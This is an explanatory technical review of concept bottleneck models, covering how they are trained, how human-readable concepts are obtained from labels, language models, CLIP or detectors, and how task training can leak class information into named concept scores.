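# Whether Concept Bottleneck Models Keep Human-Readable Meaning When Trained for Accuracy

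## What a concept bottleneck is and what its concepts promise

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores the input on a list of concepts that people have words for, such as "white belly" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer only from those scores. A person can read the scores, work out which ones determined the answer, and overwrite any that look wrong. An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to label, without producing concept scores that a person could check or change.

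The idea predates the current wave of deep learning. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues recognised faces, and Lampert and colleagues animals, by first predicting attributes that people had chosen, but neural networks without this step soon became more accurate than both. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the approach with a method that fits almost any network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the labels for its concept. They tested the method on photographs of birds and on knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from ten features that radiologists assess.

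Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than a hundred papers on such models, two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. They list explanation, correction and debugging as reasons for the interest. Debugging here means checking whether an error came from wrong concept scores or from a wrong prediction based on correct scores. All three uses require the score named "white belly" to measure whether the image shows a white belly, but training for accuracy can change what the score measures without changing its name.

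### One photograph, from pixels to species

In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, the input x is the grid of pixels in a photograph, say of a blue jay. A large image network, Inception-v3, turns the pixels into 112 numbers called concept scores, one per concept. The layer that outputs them is the concept layer, or bottleneck. The label predictor, a single linear layer, turns the 112 scores into 200 totals, one per species, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. If g is everything up to the concept scores and f is the label predictor, the whole model is f(g(x)).

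Shrink the list to three concepts to see the arithmetic. Suppose the concept layer gives 3.0 to "blue crown", 2.0 to "black bill" and −0.5 to "white belly", because a branch hides most of the belly. (The concepts are real entries in the bird model; the numbers are invented.) Raw scores like these are logits. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts them to probabilities, here 0.95, 0.88 and 0.38. The label predictor holds one weight for every pair of species and concept, 22,400 in the full model, and adds up weight times score:

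Blue jay: 1.0 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × (−0.5) = 3.5

Indigo bunting: 1.2 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 − 0.8 × (−0.5) = 4.4

So the model answers "indigo bunting", a small bird that is blue nearly all over. The sums also show that the error came from the belly score, which took half a point from the jay and gave 0.4 to the bunting. Anyone who can make out white feathers behind the branch would know to correct that score.

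### Corrections and hints

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value and recomputes the model's answer. Setting the belly score to 2.5 raises the jay's score to 6.5 and lowers the bunting's to 2.0, without retraining.

A logit has no natural maximum, so correcting a concept requires choosing a number to mean "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training images for "present" and the 5th for "absent". On birds they corrected related concepts together, because a person who reports a red wing has also ruled out a black one. They call the bird results optimistic because the corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the simulated expert never made a mistake. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

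Intervening on a concept changes its value inside the model but does not show what would happen if the concept changed in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, yet giving the model the correct value for swelling can still improve the arthritis grade it predicts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that people can also use interventions to give the model hints. A radiologist who already knows about a bone spur can enter it before the model processes the x-ray, which would be hard to do by editing pixels. Alongside task accuracy and concept accuracy, the paper lists "intervenability" as something to measure, meaning whether the model's answer improves as a person supplies more true concept values.

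The concept layer can pass either soft or hard concepts to the label predictor. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish the two by whether the score is thresholded. A soft concept is a continuous score, such as the 0.38 for the jay's belly, while a hard concept is only yes or no, so 0.38 becomes "no". Soft concepts preserve the model's uncertainty, which can affect the answer. A half-hidden belly might score 0.38 instead of 0.01, but thresholding would turn both scores into "no". Logits are also soft, and the label predictor takes them as input in the sequentially and jointly trained bird models.

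### The birds and their labels

Most of the research on these models relies on one dataset, usually called CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr and annotated by online workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers marked the positions of 15 body parts and answered 28 questions per image about colours, patterns and shapes, which together make 312 yes-or-no attributes. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet, a collection commonly used to pretrain image networks, so a network's pretraining may have included test images.

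The attribute labels are noisy. Each came from a single worker who was not a birdwatcher, and workers sometimes disagreed about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the photographs of crows are marked "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112.

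The cut left an odd selection of concepts, listed in PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for such models. The list includes "blue crown" and "blue forehead" but not "blue wing" or "curved bill", a common example in papers about concept bottlenecks.

After the vote, every photograph of a species carries the same 112 labels, whatever the photograph shows. A jay with its belly out of frame still has the label "white belly". Where males and females differ in plumage, both get the labels of the sex photographed more often. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions and consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset. For their x-ray labels, radiologists assessed each knee, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels. Researchers call the bird labels class-level and the x-ray labels instance-level.

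### Three ways to train

Training means adjusting the network's weights to shrink a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. A concept bottleneck has two kinds of error to shrink, and the joint loss adds them:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The task loss compares the predicted species with the true one, and each concept loss compares one concept score with its label. The builder sets λ (lambda), the weight of each concept loss relative to the task loss. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary classifier with a narrow middle layer. As λ grows, the concept layer comes to depend on the concept labels alone. Koh and colleagues looked for the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

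In joint training, both halves of the model learn at once from this sum, so an error in predicting the species leads to adjustments in the concept layer as well as the label predictor. In sequential training, the concept layer learns from concept labels only, then stays fixed while the label predictor learns from its scores. Independent training trains the concept layer the same way, but the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted scores only when the finished model is used.

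| Bird model | What the concept layer learns from | What the label predictor reads in training | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept labels | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | Concept labels | Predicted scores | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | Concept and species labels | Predicted scores | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard (no concept loss) | Species labels | Unnamed activations | 82.5% | – |

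Joint training thus recovers most of the accuracy that the other two regimes lose. Koh and colleagues attribute this to its freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task. On the x-rays, all three concept models matched or slightly beat the standard one, so there was no lost accuracy to recover.

Concept accuracy can be misleading because absent labels outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average. A model that always answered "absent" would be about 90% accurate. The F1 score is less prone to this problem, because it combines the share of predicted presences that are correct with the share of true presences the model finds. The bottleneck models reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1.

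Independent training, however, gained the most from corrections on both datasets. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what a person enters during an intervention. The joint bird model did better under correction when Koh and colleagues fed its label predictor probabilities instead of logits, but its accuracy before any correction fell from 80.1% to 77.6%.

### When a list of concepts is complete

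A label predictor that sees only concepts can be only as accurate as those concepts allow. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga, a model will struggle to recognise reptiles if its concept list omits "scales". A concept set is complete if it holds all the information in the input that is relevant to the label.

The mutual information between two quantities, written I(A; B), is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, usually measured in bits. It is zero when the two are independent. Picking one species out of 200 equally likely ones takes about 7.6 bits. A hard (yes-or-no) concept supplies at most one bit, so telling all 200 species apart takes at least eight of them. A single continuous score has no such limit. The conditional version, I(Y; X | C), measures how much the input X can add to what the concepts C already reveal about the answer Y. Espinosa Zarlenga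 calls a concept set complete when this quantity is close to zero.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier defined a completeness score for explaining existing models. They find the best accuracy obtainable by feeding only the concept scores back into the rest of the model, subtract the accuracy of random guessing, and divide by the full model's accuracy minus the same amount. A complete set of concepts scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. In their example, the model must tell whether a row of fair coins has an odd number of heads. Knowing every coin gives a score of 1, but knowing all but one gives 0, because the missing coin is equally likely to make the total odd or even. A set missing a single concept can therefore score 0, and completeness can't be inferred from the importance of each concept on its own.

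Whether the bird concepts are complete depends on which labels are used. The voted labels give each species its own pattern of 112 values, so the pattern identifies the species and the set is complete by construction. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, go by what annotators saw in each photograph and call the dataset incomplete. The second reading seems more useful for judging a model that must work from photographs.

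If the concept set is incomplete, the builder can accept lower accuracy or add a side channel that gives the label predictor information outside the concept scores. Koh and colleagues considered a side channel but noted that it may also carry information about "white belly", so that correcting the "white belly" score would correct only part of what the model uses.

### Ready-made parts

Concept labels are expensive, and many later designs avoid them by building on a network already trained by someone else. If the builder keeps that network's weights fixed and trains only small layers on top, the network is called a frozen backbone. This saves computation, and it means that training for the answer can change how the new layers combine the image features but not the features themselves.

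The backbone is often CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and a second encoder does the same for text. Training uses large batches of pairs and adjusts both encoders so that the arrows of true pairs point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The trained encoders can then give a photograph a concept score for how closely it matches a phrase such as "a bird with a white belly", without any labelled examples. This reference uses "language-defined concept" to mean a concept that somebody wrote down before the concept layer was trained.

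A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, discovers concepts in a network that has already been trained. It takes the activations from one of the network's layers, which are the numbers passing through that layer, and learns to reconstruct them from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, an activation a is approximately z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, where each d is a direction, each z measures how strongly that direction is active, and most of the z's are zero. There are many more directions than numbers in the activation. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which applies the method to CLIP, enforces sparsity by keeping only the largest z's in each batch and setting the rest to zero. The autoencoder is not given a list of concepts to find, so the ones it discovers have no names at first, though a person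 or another model may name them afterwards.

### What one accuracy figure can hide

Models with the same task accuracy, say 80%, can have very different concept layers. Concept accuracy measures how often a model's score for a concept, such as "white belly", agrees with the labels for that concept, so it is limited by those labels. Koh and colleagues add the usual caveat that a skewed test set can reward a model for relying on a spurious correlation.

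A concept score can agree with its labels and still contain other information. Suppose the "white belly" score is near 0.9 for blue jays and near 0.7 for another white-bellied species. Both scores round to the correct label, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor receives the unrounded scores and can use the difference to tell the two species apart, even though both have white bellies. This is leakage, information in the concept layer that helps predict the answer but is not part of the named concepts. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, a single concept's score leaks when it has higher mutual information with the answer than the true concept label does.

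A concept score has grounding when it responds to the same evidence a person would use, so a score for "white belly" should depend on the belly. (Knab and colleagues use the word more broadly, for detecting concepts in data.) When labels are assigned by class, every blue jay carries the same ones, so a network could recognise the species from its head and then output all the jay's labels, including the one for its belly. Saralajew and colleagues observe that such a lookup would earn 100% concept accuracy without examining the image for any of the attributes. It would also undermine interventions, because the label predictor would have learned to treat the belly score as a sign of the species. If a person looked at the belly and corrected the score, the predictor would use a correction about the belly's colour as information about the species.

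## Building the concept layer from concepts written in language

To avoid paying for hand-made labels like those of the bird dataset, many builders now take the concepts from text and use a pretrained network to label the images. They obtain phrases, discard the unsuitable ones, score each training image against each remaining phrase, and fit a label predictor to the scores. The predictor is usually sparse: most of its weights are zero, so each class depends on a short list of concepts.

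Four methods carry out these steps differently. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) adds a concept layer to an already trained network. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, in which the language model GPT-3 writes the concepts and CLIP scores them. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also uses GPT-3 and CLIP, but trains a new layer to imitate CLIP's scores, so the method works with any image network. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with labels from an object detector.

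### Obtaining the phrases

Post-hoc CBM can start from pictures instead of words. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of images, with the concept present in one image of each pair and absent from the other. The images need not come from the task's own dataset. For example, a cancer classifier trained on one collection of skin photographs used eight concepts taken from another. Where no example images exist, the method takes phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts about everyday words. ConceptNet lists whiskers as something a cat has and a bumper as part of a truck.

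ConceptNet covers specialist classes poorly. When Oikarinen and colleagues built a bird model from ConceptNet phrases, its accuracy was 2.19%, against 74.31% with phrases from GPT-3, because ConceptNet had nothing on names such as "Groove billed Ani". In their standard recipe, they ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the first request returns phrases such as "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". The second can make "a gas station" a concept for recognising cars. For birds they used only the first request. VLG-CBM follows the same recipe.

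LaBo gathers far more text, with 500 sentences per class from five prompts about appearance, colour, pattern and shape. A smaller language model then splits the sentences into phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest".

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses one of the 2023 recipe's prompts word for word, along with several of its filters. Other recent papers change the language model's output or input. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) has GPT-4o combine body parts with attributes. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives GPT-4.1-mini batches of training images from one class and collects short noun phrases, so the phrases can describe what the images show as well as what people have written about the class.

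Language models can suggest different concepts on different runs. Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their concepts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and got 4,380 phrases instead of 4,523. Accuracy changed only from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the two models could list different concepts with different weights for the same photograph. Both explanations looked relevant, and the difference in accuracy was too small to choose between them.

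### Filtering them

Label-free CBM applies five filters. Oikarinen and colleagues show the filters' effect on the 177 phrases that GPT-3 produced for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

| Reason for deleting a phrase | Cut-off | Examples deleted | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | Over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
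| Too close to a class name | Text similarity above 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Too close to another phrase | Text similarity above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Too weak a match to the images | Mean of the five best CLIP similarities below 0.25 | "legs", "a mechanic" | 147 |
| Poorly reproduced by the concept layer | Agreement with CLIP below 0.45 | "a wheel", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

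The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts absent from the training images, but it deleted "legs" from a dataset full of horses, deer and dogs. The filter measures CLIP's response, which Oikarinen and colleagues found to be weak on such low-resolution images.

Filtering the concepts barely affects accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.26% with all five filters and 86.56% with none. But without them, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" went to "cars", "car" and "a car", which repeat the class name without explaining the prediction. Training the model to predict the right class does not discourage this, so the builder has to prevent it separately. Oikarinen and colleagues set most of the filter cut-offs by trial and error, looking for models with useful explanations.

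Other domains need different cut-offs. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies similar filters to chest x-rays, using a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It allows phrases of up to 50 characters and turns each phrase's similarity scores into a hard concept by sorting them into two clusters.

LaBo selects phrases by a formula instead. For each class it looks for the set that maximises

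α × (total discriminability of the chosen phrases) + β × (total similarity of every candidate phrase to its nearest chosen one)

where α and β are weights that the builder tunes. The second term favours variety, since a set of near-duplicates leaves many candidates without a close neighbour. The first favours phrases that CLIP matches to few classes. It takes the average similarity between a phrase and the training images of each class, rescales these averages to sum to 1, and computes their negative entropy, the sum of p × log p. With two classes, a phrase that splits 0.9 to 0.1 scores −0.33 and one that splits evenly scores −0.69, so the formula prefers the first. Adding a phrase helps less when the set already holds similar ones. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that picking the best phrase one at a time comes within a constant factor of the best possible set.

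Yang and colleagues keep 50 phrases per class by default, which makes 10,000 for the bird dataset. The formula helps most when training images are scarce. With one image per class, average accuracy over eleven datasets was 63.0% using the formula and 59.2% using random selection. With all the training images, it was 85.7% and 85.1%.

A newer test, from *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), evaluates a whole list of phrases before any training. It computes each image's similarity to every phrase, converts the similarities to proportions and takes their entropy, which is low when a few phrases stand out. A second version first averages the similarities over each class, to check whether the phrases that stand out are also relevant to the answer. Irrelevant lists produce a broader, bell-shaped spread of similarities. The test measures how selective the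 phrases are, so a "white belly" phrase that matched white tails just as sharply would pass.

### Scoring an image against a phrase

Post-hoc CBM represents a concept as a direction in the space of image features. A support vector machine can learn this direction from example images by finding a flat boundary between those with the concept and those without it. The concept vector c is perpendicular to that boundary. CLIP's text encoder can also produce c from a phrase. The concept score for an image is (h · c) / ‖c‖², where h is the list of features that the backbone computes for the image. This score measures how far the image lies in the direction of c.

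On CIFAR-10, concepts from text gave 83.3% accuracy and concepts from example images gave 77.7%, compared with 88.8% for the original network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 206 text concepts and 170 image concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text. They warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

LaBo scores a phrase against an image by taking the dot product of their CLIP embeddings, which requires no further training. LaBo must use CLIP's own image encoder because the two embeddings have to lie in the same space. The text version of post-hoc CBM has the same restriction.

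Label-free CBM avoids it by learning a projection, a grid of weights that turns the features of any backbone into concept scores. For the birds, the projection turns 512 features into 211 scores, which takes about 108,000 weights. To train the weights for one phrase, Oikarinen and colleagues compare the layer's scores for that phrase over all the training images with CLIP's similarities for the same images. They rescale both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and adjust the weights to maximize the cosine similarity between the lists. Cubing turns a 3 into 27 but leaves a 1 unchanged, so the images with the most extreme scores affect the result most. This step uses no class labels. The trained score imitates CLIP's response to the phrase, including any mistakes.

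VLG-CBM gets yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that takes written phrases and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image, each with a confidence score. A phrase counts as present if at least one of its boxes scores above 0.15. The concept layer learns to predict these labels, as in the sequential training of earlier models. Some training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's phrase, which pushes the layer to use the part of the image where the detector found the concept.

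The detector, however, receives only the phrases that the language model wrote for the image's own class. Suppose "a white belly" is on the blue jay's list but missing from the list of another white-bellied bird. Every photograph of the second bird gets the label "absent", whatever the belly looks like. A concept layer that learns these labels well has to tell the two species apart, and its "white belly" score will pass that difference on to the label predictor. Class information can therefore enter the score through the concept labels, before any training to predict the class.

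### What the task loss can change

All four methods fix the concept scores before training the label predictor, so the task loss can't change them, whereas it could in Koh and colleagues' joint training. The class labels can still influence the concept layer in other ways, which are listed in the last column.

| Method | What sets the concept scores | What the task loss can change | Where class labels enter earlier |
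|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Vectors from example images or CLIP's text encoder | The sparse label predictor | The bird and skin backbones, which learned the same task |
| LaBo | CLIP's two encoders, with no further training | The weight of every phrase for every class | The choice of phrases |
| Label-free CBM | A projection that matches CLIP's similarities | The sparse label predictor | The bird and ImageNet backbones, which learned the same task |
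| VLG-CBM | A layer that matches the detector's labels | The sparse label predictor | The phrases the detector receives for each image, and the same backbones as Label-free CBM |

A hybrid version of post-hoc CBM adds a trainable linear layer that maps the image features directly to the answer. This layer is a side channel, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit it last, with everything else fixed.

The three sparse methods add to the task loss a penalty on the size of the label predictor's weights, which drives most of these weights to exactly zero. Label-free CBM keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. LaBo has no such penalty, but it passes its weights through a function that makes them all positive, so a white belly can't count directly against a species. It also gives each phrase a higher starting weight for the class that GPT-3 wrote it for. Training can change these weights, but the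 starting values help considerably when there are few training images.

A short list of weights makes the model easier to repair by hand. Oikarinen and colleagues found a photograph of a hamper that their ImageNet model misclassified as a shopping basket. They raised the weight of the concept "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it for shopping baskets. Five such edits, which changed ten weights out of 4.5 million, corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong.

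Thirty concepts are still more than most people will read, and an explanation that shows only the top five can mislead. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in several bird classifiers. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, so many predictions had depended on concepts that a top-five explanation would leave out. They train VLG-CBM with an average of five weights per class from the start. It reaches 75.8% accuracy on the birds, close to the unrestricted network's 76.7%, while Label-free CBM falls to 53.5% under the same limit.

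Even when concept scores are fixed and accurately named, the label predictor can combine them in ways that have little to do with their names. Tapli and colleagues point out that in Label-free CBM a linear projection feeds a linear predictor, and two linear layers in a row amount to one. If W₁ turns image features h into scores and W₂ turns scores into answers, the model computes W₂W₁h, where W₂W₁ is a single matrix. With enough phrases and unrestricted weights, training can produce a W₂ that cancels the effect of W₁ and rebuilds an ordinary classifier, which helps explain why random words can perform as well as real concepts.

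The argument is weaker for a sparse model. The Label-free bird model has 211 scores for 512 features and about 30 weights per class, so it can't reproduce every possible classifier. To address the problem, Tapli and colleagues compute the scores with two layers and set negative values between the layers to zero, so the weights no longer reduce to a single matrix. This removes the algebraic shortcut, but the predictor can still use any information a score carries.

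### Phrases that cannot be seen

Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" and "location" among Label-free CBM's concepts. GPT-3 had generated plausible descriptions of the classes, but a photograph can't show a sound. CLIP still gives any image a similarity score for "loud music", presumably a higher one for images of stages and crowds. If the similarity is high enough, the phrase passes the filter meant to remove absent concepts, and the score may then help predict the label. In that case, the prediction can have a sensible basis that the concept's name misdescribes, and a person asked to correct the score would have nothing in the image to check.

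LaBo's lists contain similar cases. The top three concepts for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, include "generally not painful", and one concept for the arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". Both are facts about the class, but a reader could easily take them for observations about the picture.

VLG-CBM deletes any phrase for which the detector never draws a confident enough box. Tapli and colleagues object that this also removes context and abstract relations that can matter for understanding a scene. They have a point about scenes, where "a formal occasion" may be the right idea even though no box contains it. The stricter rule seems preferable for a bird or a skin lesion, where a person should be able to check each score against the image. Phrases that combine a part and an attribute avoid most of the problem.

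Some visible differences are also hard to put into words. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of two snake species that differ in fine patterns. Adding more phrases from the same language model is unlikely to supply the missing concept.

### Phrases that nearly name the class

A concept such as "a cat" makes the explanation circular when the answer is "cat". Label-free CBM removes concepts whose text is too similar to a class name. LaBo searches each concept for the class name and replaces it with a general word, so "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". If all the words of the name appear in a different order, as in "a cake made of carrot" for the class "carrot cake", LaBo deletes the concept.

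Word-matching rules miss phrases that identify the class in other words. LaBo's top concepts for the Barberton daisy include "named after the city of barberton", and those for the tiger lily include "scientific name is lilium columbianum". When Srivastava and colleagues limited LaBo to five concepts per class, the largest contribution for one bird photograph came from "closely related to the goldfinch". Such a phrase can work as a class name because CLIP learned from captions, which often name the objects in the image. The phrase may score highly because the image looks like a goldfinch, in which case the model has recognised the bird before using the concept that is supposed to be evidence for it.

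Yang and colleagues found that keeping class names in the concept phrases raised LaBo's accuracy on all five datasets they tested, from 76.0% to 77.8% on photographs of food. They also tried phrases from Wikipedia and from WordNet, a dictionary database. CLIP places these phrases closer to the class names than it places GPT-3's, and they gave slightly higher accuracy with 16 images per class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the human-written text is less interpretable because it tends to repeat the class name's features instead of describing the class.

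### Phrases in doubt for a given image

A phrase, like the voted bird labels, can be true of a species but not of a particular photograph. VLG-CBM handles this by using a single cut-off of 0.15 for all phrases. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) starts from the same phrases and detector but chooses the cut-off by calibration.

The method keeps a phrase for an image if the detector's confidence is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ admits phrases detected with less confidence. Three losses, each between 0 and 1, grade the set of phrases kept for an image. The first is low if the phrases match the image well compared with the phrases of other classes, the second if every phrase on the class's list closely resembles one in the set, and the third if the kept phrases differ from one another. For each loss, the builder chooses a limit α on its average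 value.

Li and Huai set aside N calibration images and find the smallest λ at which the average loss is at most α − (1 − α)/N. With a limit of 0.2 and 1,000 images, the average must be at most 0.1992, a small margin that allows for the finite sample. They repeat this for all three losses and use the largest λ. This method, conformal risk control, guarantees that the expected losses on a new image stay within the limits. It assumes only that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference.

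The limits on the three losses prevent the cut-off from discarding too much, and choosing the smallest λ keeps the sets short. Li and Huai present this as protection against hallucinated concepts, but neither step bounds the share of kept phrases that are false, because the losses never rise as the set grows, even when the added phrase is wrong for the image. Bounding that share would require a loss that counts false phrases, and so at least some images that people have labelled.

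A strict cut-off can leave a rare concept with few examples. Li and Huai create more examples by pasting a patch that shows the concept into other images of the same class, avoiding the bounding boxes of concepts already in those images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses a related shortage by treating CLIP's labels as noisy and often missing. Its model learns which concepts tend to occur together, and its hardest test keeps only 3% of the concept labels.

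### Scoring documents

With text, a language model can read the document and the concept together. In Ludan and colleagues' Text Bottleneck Models (2024), GPT-4 scores each document on written concepts such as "food quality", and a linear predictor learns the answer from the scores. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), the documents with the highest task loss go back to the language model after each round, and it uses them to propose more concepts. The task loss can change the predictor's weights and influence which concepts are added, but it can't change how GPT-4 scores a document.

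Labeling concepts with a language model takes one query for each pair of document and concept. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 266,560,000 queries for a dataset of 560,000 encyclopedia entries and 476 concepts. The original experiments used about 250 examples per dataset. *ClinStructor*, designed for clinical notes, has the language model extract all the relevant features in one step instead of repeated rounds.

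Training a layer to predict the concepts from a language model's internal representation avoids the need for queries on new documents. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) is an early example, and its concepts can take more than two values. Sun and colleagues get the training targets for their text classifier from a sentence-embedding model, which measures the similarity between a document and a phrase, much as CLIP does for an image and a phrase. Scoring their largest datasets this way took about 1.6 hours, while a language model took 8.8 hours to score 1,000 documents.

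They then correct the targets using each document's class label. ChatGPT wrote the concepts separately for each class, so every concept belongs to one class. The correction sets a concept's target to zero for documents from any other class. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, this raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

Suppose "delicious food" is on the list for positive reviews. A one-star review that praises the food and complains about everything else gets a target of zero for "delicious food", although the phrase applies. Both the language model and the concept layer learn from these targets, so the score for "delicious food" shifts towards meaning "a positive review that mentions good food". The task loss trains only the final sparse layer, as in the image methods, but the class labels have already altered the concept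 targets. Much of the gain in accuracy may come from this change of meaning.

### A concept layer inside a language model

A model that generates text needs far more concepts than a classifier, because almost any subject may come up. Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two parallel paths in this version, one with named concepts and one without. Adversarial training penalises the unnamed path whenever a second network can recover the concepts from it, which removes concept information from that path.

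The largest current example is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it with a concept layer from the start. Since no suitable list of concepts existed, they extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator model to label passages with these concepts and applied it to over a trillion tokens (word fragments).

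The concept layer sits just before the output layer. Each concept is a direction, and the model adds the active ones to an unnamed part and a remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each candidate token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these pieces. Scaling a concept's direction strengthens or suppresses that concept.

Madsen and colleagues use joint training on a much larger scale, training for concepts and text prediction at the same time, so the task loss can reshape the backbone and the concept layer as well as the output. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller training runs covering a thousandfold range of computation, the penalty for adding the concept layer stayed small and fixed. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more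 of each prediction through them and less through the remainder.

These trends are evidence against the idea that a more capable model must rely less on its named concepts. But the exact split measures only how much a direction contributed to a token, not whether the direction matches its name. The training labels came from the annotator, so if the annotator applies a concept too broadly, the model can learn the broader meaning under the same name.

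## Learning concepts first and naming them afterwards, or never

A written list of concepts can include things that no photograph shows, such as "loud music", and leave out differences that people find hard to describe. Some builders therefore let a network learn whatever concepts help it represent or classify images, and look for words only afterwards. The network can detect any concept it learns this way, because its own activations define the concept. But the concept may mean nothing to a person, and a word attached to it later may be wrong.

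### Concepts shown by example

In 2018, two years before Koh and colleagues revived concept bottlenecks, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks. One part of the network turns the input into a short list of concept scores. Another part uses the same input to compute a weight for each concept and class. The network then multiplies each concept score by its weight for a class and adds the results to get that class's total. Unlike the weights in most concept bottleneck models, these can differ from one input to the next, so training includes a penalty that keeps them nearly constant across similar inputs.

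Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used no concept labels. They trained the concepts to be sparse and to hold enough information to reconstruct the input. To explain a concept, they show the inputs that score highest on it. For handwritten digits, these inputs might share a slanted stroke, but the viewer has to work that out. This avoids giving a concept the wrong name, but anyone who wants to correct its score must first guess what it measures.

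### Learned vectors as a way of choosing words

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) use learned concepts only as a temporary step. Their method, LM4CV, starts from a large pool of GPT-3 phrases, as LaBo does, and aims to find a few dozen that are enough for the task.

The builder chooses the number of concepts, say 32. Training then adjusts 32 vectors in CLIP's embedding space, together with a classifier, to predict the right class. The task loss alone could move the vectors far from any phrase. Yan and colleagues therefore penalize each vector's Mahalanobis distance from the phrases, which is its distance from the average phrase, adjusted for how widely the phrases spread in each direction.

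After training, LM4CV goes through the vectors in order and assigns each the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. No phrase may appear twice, so a later vector may get only its second- or third-closest phrase. The method then discards the vectors, scores every image against the chosen phrases with CLIP, and trains a new linear classifier on those scores.

On the bird dataset, 32 phrases gave 60.3% accuracy and 200 gave 63.9%, while LaBo reached 60.9% with 200. All 312 human-annotated yes-or-no attributes gave only 47.4%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to noise in the human labels.

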